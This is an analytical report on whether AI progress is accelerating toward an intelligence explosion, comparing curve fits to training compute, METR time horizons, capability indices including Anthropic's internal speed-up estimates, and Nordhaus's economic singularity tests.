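In 2024 Epoch AI fitted four curves to the training compute of AI models released between 2010 and May 2024: an exponential, an exponential with a kink where the growth rate changes, an exponential with a break where compute also jumps to a new level, and a hyperbola. Epoch AI compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and repeated each comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

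Epoch AI's widest set contains "notable" models, which are highly cited, historically important, widely used, or the best at a recognised test when they came out. The frontier set contains models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. The table gives the BIC for each curve. A lower BIC is better, and scores can only be compared within a row.

| Models | Exponential | Kink | Break with a jump | Hyperbola | Resamples in which the hyperbola beat the exponential |
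|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 | 24% |
| Frontier models | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 | 0% |
| Frontier models without two AlphaGo systems | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 | 0% |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 693.3 | 0% |
| Ten largest language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 | 0% |

Training compute for all notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and the exponential scored best. It beat the hyperbola by only 2.7 points, or odds of about four to one in its favor if both curves seemed equally likely beforehand. The hyperbola did slightly better in cross-validation. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

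These models provide little information about a change of pace. The kink's date could fall almost anywhere between November 2013 and October 2023, and the growth rate after it could be anything from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. The upper figure is absurd, and arises because some resamples put the kink near the end of the record, where a handful of models determines the slope.

The result is much clearer at the frontier, where the hyperbola scored 36.7 points worse than the exponential and did worse in every resample. Growth had slowed, but the growth rate of this kind of hyperbola can only rise. Both curves with a break scored far better than the exponential. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, make the slowdown look larger because they used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games. Without them, Epoch AI prefers a model with a kink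 around 2018, after which training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, compared with an average of 5.3-fold over the whole period.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that training compute grew quickly before 2018 because developers were running small experiments compared with what available hardware allowed. In this explanation, growth slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP because developers then needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

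Language models later followed a similar pattern. From June 2017 to May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, about twice as fast as that of notable models overall. But language models had started small, and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year once the largest of them caught up with the rest of the field around mid-2020. In 2019, someone who followed only language models could have mistaken this catching up for a general acceleration.

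The starting date matters as much for training compute as it does for hardware. Growth before 2010 was much slower, and Epoch AI notes that data that include those years might suggest smooth acceleration. But the data on the largest models since about 2018 do not support hyperbolic growth.

### Compute growth up to late 2026

Data from the years since May 2024 provide a new test. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 2024 estimate for the largest language models after mid-2020 was also fivefold a year.

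A large acceleration would have changed that number. If growth had risen from fivefold to tenfold a year in May 2024, the average from mid-2020 to late 2026 would be about 6.5-fold. A small or very recent acceleration could go undetected. But training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 13 doublings, which is enough to detect a doubling time that shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling, even if every estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

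Growth in the supply of new computing power has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, enter the figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports a sign of renewed growth: the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

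The world's total AI computing power passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In November, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. If that pace held from January, the total would have passed 30 million by November.

The table compares doubling times. For costs, it gives the time in which a dollar came to buy twice as much computation.

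| Series | Earlier doubling time | Latest doubling time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU computation per dollar | 3.4 years (2005–2015) | About 21 years, or nearly 8 without one test (2015–2022) | Lengthened |
| GPU computation per dollar | 2.1 years (2006–2015) | 3.7 years (2015–2022) | Lengthened |
| AI chip performance per dollar | About 1.7 years (2016–2025, from two chips) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) | Held |
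| Largest AI cluster or site | 9 months (supercomputers) | 7 months (data centres, 2024–2026) | Possibly shortened, but the measures differ |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | About 5 months (2023) | 9 months (since 2024) | Lengthened |
| Training compute of the largest language models | About 5 months (mid-2020 to May 2024) | 5.2 months (2020 to late 2026) | Held |

### Spending, power and chip supply

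Even a clear bend in these series could have causes other than AI improving AI. Rising spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 in compute growth is close to the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.

If budgets stopped growing while chips kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time of training compute would lengthen from about five months to about 20. The line on a logarithmic plot would suddenly become much less steep, even if AI research were going better than ever. In 2023, by contrast, sales of new computing power grew sixfold in a year because demand jumped, as companies rushed to buy H100 chips after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

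The sales figures behind Epoch AI's price series separate growth in spending from gains in performance per dollar. In 2025 dollars, spending on the chips in the series was about $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023, $38.5 billion a year later and $60.1 billion at the end of 2025. It grew 2.5-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. Computing power grew more evenly, 3.6-fold and then 2.8-fold, because the Blackwell chips gave much more performance for the money. A plot of computing power alone would not show how much spending growth had slowed.

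Finance may slow compute growth further. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings or raise money from lenders and investors. They can keep doing so for as long as investors expect AI to be profitable, so compute growth depends partly on that expectation.

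Electricity is another limit. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, power use has to grow about 1.9-fold a year. The 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 required more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. A power shortage could flatten the compute series while algorithms kept improving, and a large new supply could steepen it with no change in AI research.

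Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so stronger competition could raise performance per dollar without any improvement in the chips, and strong demand could lower it. Epoch AI's index also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, so a shift towards those chips makes average performance per dollar look better than it would at the prices outside buyers would pay.

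Chip factories and data centres take years to build. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a new chip factory doubles every three years. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to complete, and many of the largest sites due to open by early 2028 were already under construction in 2026. If AI systems began to speed up research sharply in 2027, the record for the largest site would therefore barely reflect the change before early 2028.

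## Testing measures of AI capability

Training compute has stayed on its trend, but several measures of what AI models can do began rising faster around 2024. A software explosion would probably appear in these measures first, so it matters whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and refitted the trend. The table shows the doubling times for the old and new tasks, with 95 percent intervals where METR gave them.

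| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Restricting the data to recent models shortens the estimated doubling time with either set of tasks. With the old tasks, the confidence interval for models since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period, so the difference could be noise. With the new tasks, the interval since 2023 lies just below the whole-period interval from the old tasks. METR calculates these intervals by resampling tasks and attempts, so they leave out the uncertainty from having few models, and the new estimates include only 11 record-holders.

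The new tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had also made the trend line too steep. METR explains that its program had penalised steep success curves, so every model's curve was a little too shallow. This made the strongest models' horizons too long, because these models succeed at most of the tasks and a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50 percent too late. It made weak models' horizons too short. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. The record horizon had doubled more than six times since late 2023,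 so this changes the estimated pace by only about 5 percent.

Dror Poleg, who republishes METR's results, reports fitted doubling times of about 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023, using data to April 2026. Together, the newest models and the correction therefore barely changed the since-2023 figure.

### One kink can look like steady acceleration

The estimated doubling time falls from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting date of the fit moves later. A single increase in the growth rate would produce the same pattern as continuing acceleration, because the three fits overlap and each later starting date drops some of the slow years while keeping all the fast ones.

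Suppose one quantity doubles every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months in 2024 and 2025. The growth rate of another rises by the same amount every year, so its doubling time falls smoothly from 23 months at the start of 2019 to 3.5 months at the end of 2025. With evenly spaced and perfectly accurate measurements, exponential fits give almost the same results for both:

| Data since | Doubling time with one kink | Doubling time with smooth acceleration |
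|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 2023 | 4.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 2024 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |

To tell them apart, a researcher must look for further acceleration after the supposed kink. METR's January estimates allow a rough check. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 117 days. It then doubled every 113 days to reach 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The pace hardly changed, as would be expected after a kink. But if the first period starts with GPT-4o, released in May 2024 with a horizon of about five minutes, the horizon doubled every 80 days in that period, and growth then slowed. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

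The test tasks may explain part of the horizon's fast growth in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and the best models crossed that range in 2024. GPT-4o was near the bottom of the range, and OpenAI's o1 had reached about 40 minutes by December, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. This effect cannot explain the growth in 2025, when the horizon was already above 30 minutes and still doubled in under four months, so some kink remains. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also reads the chart as two trends with a break in 2024, and puts the later doubling time at about 3.5 months.

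Uncertain human completion times probably don't explain the kink either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to faster professionals, which would have made the recorded times for those tasks too short and the measured trend less steep than the true one.

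The newest measurements are the least useful for detecting further acceleration. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was about twice the previous record. Its 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. This range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. Correcting errors in task lengths would reduce the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR found that the correction made little difference to the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be only a statistical artefact.

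### Four curves that fit equally well

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line to the horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) does both in one step. In Moss's analysis, a model's chance of succeeding at a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time people need, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's method treats them as equally hard.

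Moss then tried four curves for how ability grows over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can curve upward or downward, and an S-curve levels off at a ceiling. On METR's January task set, Moss found that all four fit about equally well. They score almost the same at predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ widely. The table shows each curve's forecast dates for a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95 percent intervals.

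| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's 131 days. Fitting a quadratic instead changes the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. Moss warns that even the analysis's intervals are too narrow, because it treats the human times as exactly known.

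Moss takes the fitted power law's upward bend as evidence against growth slower than exponential, because the curve could also have bent downward. This evidence is weak, since the S-curve fits about as well and does slow down.

Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the singularity date. The analysis was Bayesian, so it started with a range of plausible values for each parameter, called the prior, which the data could then shift or narrow. The data barely changed the range Moss had chosen for the singularity date, so any such date estimated from them would mainly reflect the prior.

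A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves would probably fit those early years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit best. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined old and new estimates, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points instead of 6. The longer record also showed a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, and no single smooth curve fit it well. Moss did not fit a curve with a kink, the shape that the longer record most suggests.

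The rest of the exchange was about the horizon at 80 percent success. Moss had estimated that METR overstates it about tenfold, because a few unusually hard tasks lower the success rate at every length. METR staff answered that their simpler method already reflects most of this variation. A statistician who works with METR had got 80 percent horizons twice as long as METR's from a similar Bayesian model. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, and Moss agreed this might explain the gap. The dispute is about the level of the horizon. Its outcome moves Moss's 80 percent dates by roughly one to two years but provides little evidence about the shape of the curve.

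### Must the horizon outgrow every exponential?

Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which METR has called a good one, is that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential is finite at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the time horizon must grow faster than any exponential before then.

Even if the premises hold, they do not determine when the curve starts to bend. The horizon could keep doubling every four months until shortly before the system arrives, and Moss's result shows that the present data contain almost no information about that date. METR would also run out of long enough tasks before then. Ord's example of the falling error rate shows that steady improvement can produce an infinite horizon, so even a confirmed bend of this kind would be poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

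### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and included curves with a break. Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two similarly to the ECI. One combines several mathematics tests, from school competitions to research problems. The other uses WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

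On all four scales, steady progress appears as a straight line. The table lists the eight candidate curves in order of how fast they grow. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last column shows how the time horizon would grow under each curve.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Exponential |
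| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Exponential, possibly with a kink |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) | Slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Faster than exponential |
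| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI also varied which models it counted. One version used only models that beat every earlier one, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available each day. The fourth drew a line between successive records, so that a company could not seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

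Epoch AI scored each curve by fitting it to the early data and measuring how well it predicted the following six months, then adding one observation and repeating the process. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve scored best.

The reasoning split best predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. In that fit, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI is confident that progress accelerated but cannot give a precise growth rate. A single straight line best predicted WeirdML V2.

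The winning curve, the reasoning split, has constant slopes, so it describes a change from one steady pace to another rather than progress that keeps accelerating. But it has an advantage over the other seven curves because it uses information about how companies built each model, while they use only dates. The tests also cover less than two and a half years and one large change, so a quadratic can do well in them by steepening at about the right time, even if nothing accelerates afterwards.

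WeirdML V2 is weak evidence for steady progress, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that the difference could also arise because the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can easily use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Few companies have trained models for WeirdML's restricted setup.

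*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning before they answer. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. In *Think Fast*, an exponential fit horizons of this kind slightly better than a hyperbola did. Much of the acceleration since 2024 therefore seems to depend on models reasoning at length, although a small change in the growth rate could be hard to detect in a series that grows this slowly and has noisy early points.

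### Has the ECI kept speeding up?

In an earlier analysis that extends the ECI back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At the ECI's launch, five points were equated with one doubling of METR's time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of about seven and a half months and four months. METR's own series gives nearly the same doubling times, but the two measures are not independent, because Epoch AI derived the conversion from models that have both scores. Epoch AI found a smaller change in METR's series, a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

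April 2024 seems too early for reasoning models to have caused the change, since OpenAI only released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September. But the method may have dated the change too early. It fits two lines that meet at a kink, so if progress jumped and then continued at a steeper slope, the kink has to come before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump in September 2024 would put the kink in April. Epoch AI later found both a jump and a steeper slope, which fits this explanation.

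The rise after the break looks steady at first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5, another leading model, scored 150 in August 2025. That is about 18 points a year, close to the fitted 15. Whether the rise stays steady in 2026 depends on whether one counts only publicly available models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. He thinks that including the company's unreleased models rules this out.

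### A second bend at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, and compares the slope of recent scores with the earlier slope. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the ratio matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring before AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 or more in its September 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's researchers, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, estimated in their report of 5 November that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

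METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

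This is the strongest evidence so far that acceleration did not end in 2024, because the earlier slope in the comparison already comes from the fast period. If the industry-wide ECI had followed the same course, its slope would have risen from 8 points a year to 15 and then to about 28. The pace would have doubled twice, about 18 months apart, which is roughly the pattern a double exponential would show if sampled at regular intervals.

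Two unrelated changes would also produce them, just as a succession of ordinary technologies can trace a hyperbola in hardware. A ratio of two slopes assumes a kink and cannot test for smooth acceleration. If progress were still accelerating, the ratio should keep rising as new models arrive. It has gone from at least 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, but all three values lie within METR's interval, the first is only a lower bound, and the estimates share most of their data. The interval should also be wider if anyone chose October 2025 as the break because the line looked steeper from there, as Jaffe and Sherburn's work on dating breaks shows.

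METR also has doubts about the comparison. According to Infobae, it warned that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement. Outsiders cannot examine most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic redacted what METR found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but the index would show the same bend whatever the cause.

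### Work that is harder to check

Tests based on everyday research work do not yet show a comparable bend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of success curve to these four figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months.

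That is close to METR's since-2023 pace, though at a much lower level than on METR's tasks. Two dates give only an average pace, so they can't show whether the pace changed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that on the same company's tasks, the horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short record, but it doesn't support a general acceleration.

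METR has begun to test less tidy work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities still grow exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A growth rate can't be calculated from a score of zero on a new kind of task, so plotting a trend in judgement will require several more generations of models.

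### Testing for "jolts"

Some researchers have tried to detect acceleration without choosing between curves. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes looking for a positive third derivative of capability. The first derivative is the speed of progress, the second is its acceleration, and the third, which Orban calls a jolt, is how fast the acceleration changes. Orban defines superexponential growth as a sustained positive jolt.

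An ordinary exponential passes this test. The third derivative of e^(kt) is k³ × e^(kt), which is always positive when k is. Even t³ passes, though its growth rate, 3/t, falls all the time. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt is not enough to make doubling times shrink. A better test is possible with another quantity that Orban defines:

J = (C × C‴) / (C′ × C″)

J is exactly 1 for any exponential, one third for t³ and 3 for the standard hyperbola. All three functions have a positive third derivative, so a test for that can't distinguish them, but a test for J above 1 would separate the hyperbola from the other two.

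The evidence for the proposal comes from simulations. Orban generated exponential, S-shaped and jolting series and ran a detector on them. With little noise, it detected 95 percent of the jolts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other series. With heavy noise, it detected 85 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent. Orban says that tests on real data are still to come. They will be difficult because noise grows with each derivative and is greatest in the third. The result would also depend on the scale, because progress that follows a straight line on the ECI, and so has no jolt, is exponential when measured in METR's hours, and so has a permanent jolt.

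### Verdict for each series

| Series | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon since 2019 | Kink around 2024, of uncertain size | Doubling times fell from about seven months to about four, but the choice of tasks affects the change |
| METR time horizon since 2024 | Undecidable | Exponential, accelerating and flattening curves fit about equally well, and the newest estimates are very imprecise |
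| ECI to early 2026 | Kink in 2024 | The slope nearly doubled, and two steady trends predict better than one |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | Kink with the arrival of reasoning models | The reasoning split predicts best, though smoothly accelerating curves come close |
| WeirdML V2 index | Constant rate, weakly supported | A single line predicts best, but the early record is short |
| Horizon without written reasoning | Constant rate | It has doubled about once a year since 2019, though the data are noisy |
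| Anthropic's index | Second kink in late 2025, provisional; continuing acceleration undecidable | The slope ratio is clearly above 1, but it rests on one company's index and partly on unreleased models |
| OpenAI's own research tasks | Undecidable | The record covers only a few months |

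## Testing economic indicators

Economic output would probably be the last indicator to respond to an explosion that starts in software, but it has the longest official records. Nordhaus has used a growth model to work out what signs of an explosion to look for in them. In his model, whether growth explodes depends mainly on how easily computers can replace other inputs to production.

### Faster growth from steady innovation

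The model has two inputs. Labour, L, stands in for everything that grows slowly, and information capital, K, for equipment such as computers and software. A is the productivity of that capital, so AK is its effective amount. The economy saves a fixed share of output and uses it to buy more capital. Growth in output, Y, is then a weighted average:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

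The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1 percent. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of national income, which statistical agencies publish.

How capital's share, α, changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If σ is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With α at 30 percent, A growing by 10 percent a year and a constant labour force, that rate is 10 × 0.3/0.7, or about 4.3 percent. If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero as computing gets cheaper, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which labour grows. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent.

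Nordhaus works through a case with constant labour, 10 percent annual improvement in A, and σ = 1.25. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share then grows with effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is 0.2. Doubling effective capital per worker therefore raises the ratio by only 15 percent, enough to raise capital's share from 30 to 33 percent. Raising the share from 30 to 80 percent requires a 70,000-fold increase in effective capital per worker, which takes about 70 years at 16 percent annual growth. In the simulation, growth exceeds the chart's range at about that time.

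Near the end, output is roughly proportional to AK. Each unit of capital produces 10 percent more every year, so capital grows at an increasing rate even though the savings rate stays the same. The growth rate rises exponentially, although A never grows by more than 10 percent a year. Wages grow by 200 percent a year in year 80, while labour's share of income shrinks.

In this "singularity", output grows as a double exponential, so it never becomes infinite. For practical purposes, Nordhaus dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In the example, this happens when capital's share reaches about 80 percent.

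### The tests and their results

Summaries disagree about the number of tests, partly because the paper's versions list different ones. The January 2017 version introduces five tests and then adds a sixth. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson counted six predictions in the 2015 version, while Futurism counted seven indicators. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article published in 2021, lists six tests. Two of these, on the price of capital goods and on wages, are not separate tests in the 2017 version. Adding the elasticity of substitution, which the forum's list omits, would make seven. The table covers all eight tests from the 2017 version and the forum's list.

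| Test | Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1; estimates fall on both sides | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 percent | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80 percent only around 2100 |
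| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100 percent | Rising slowly | Positive, but over a century away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Accelerating, if official figures miss improvements in computing | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |
| Price of capital goods | Falling ever faster | Falling slowly, except for computers | Negative |
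| Wage growth | Rising | Slowing | Negative |

The elasticity of substitution matters most and is the hardest to measure. Published estimates for capital and labour range from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technology favoured neither input and 0.66 if it steadily favoured one. For information capital alone, substitution looked easy over most of the last century, but since 2000 the elasticity for computers has been only about 0.6. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the elasticity may not be a stable property of an economy.

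Even a reliable estimate below 1 would not rule out acceleration. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy accumulates data as it grows, which lets capital take over more tasks. Capital and labour can be complements at any given moment, but capital ends up doing nearly everything because the range of automated tasks keeps widening. Output in this model can reach infinity at a finite date, which never happens in Nordhaus's model.

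Productivity outside information technology can be used to test the common complaint that official statistics miss most of what computers contribute. If statisticians understate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity should jump. In a detailed breakdown of US industries, only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 8 percent a year.

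This check does not cover products that consumers buy directly. They make up about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Nordhaus calculates that understating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower the measured growth of the whole economy by 0.025 points. Multiplying the two figures actually gives 0.25 points, a quarter of the measured 1.0 percent. Still, an error of constant size would understate growth but would not hide an acceleration.

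The rise in capital's share, which looks like the best evidence for the model, conflicts with the fall in capital relative to output. With σ = 1.25, the ratio of effective capital to output must rise with the fifth power of capital's share, so an increase in the share from 35 to 40 percent would require the ratio to almost double. The official figures, which correct capital for quality, show the ratio falling. Unless those corrections miss most of the improvement in quality, something other than cheap computing raised capital's share. Nordhaus and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* both mention housing as a possible cause, and the latter adds that companies may be charging higher markups.

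Growth could also speed up if consumers shifted their spending towards goods that technology makes cheap, though average growth could never exceed that of the fastest-growing sector. Since 1929, US spending across 89 categories has instead shifted slightly away from such goods, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

### What negative results rule out

Hanson took the results as a failure of the model. Four of its six predictions had the wrong sign, and he judged the best estimates of the elasticity to be below 1. But he called the model far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better. On his reading, the tests are evidence against the idea that information capital was already gradually taking over, but provide little evidence about other routes to a singularity.

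The tests might also stay negative until shortly before an explosion. The introduction to the published article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, claims that they can give early warning. That is reasonable if substitution takes decades, as in the 70-year example. It is doubtful if AI systems learn to do most jobs within a few years, because σ and the growth of A could then change suddenly, and extrapolating their old values would not predict the change.

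The weights also delay the signal. Suppose information capital has a weight of 2 percent in output, and growth in its effective amount rises from 10 to 30 percent a year. Output growth then rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. At a weight of 20 percent, the same change would add 4 percentage points, which would be obvious.

### The tests on newer data

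Apart from the instructions, the newest file in Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) dates from 2019, so the published tests predate the current generation of AI.

Newer figures barely change the result for capital's share. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that labour's share of US income has fallen by about 19 percent since its peak in 1960. If the peak was around 65 percent, labour now receives about 53 percent, leaving 47 percent for everything else. Capital's share would then reach 80 percent in the mid-2090s at the pace Nordhaus extrapolated, 0.47 percentage points a year.

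AI has contributed little to the decline in the labour share so far. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that AI has reduced the share from 52 percent by between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points. Even the upper figure is smaller than one year's decline under the trend. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* attributes the long decline to globalisation, earlier automation and, later, the rise of very large firms.

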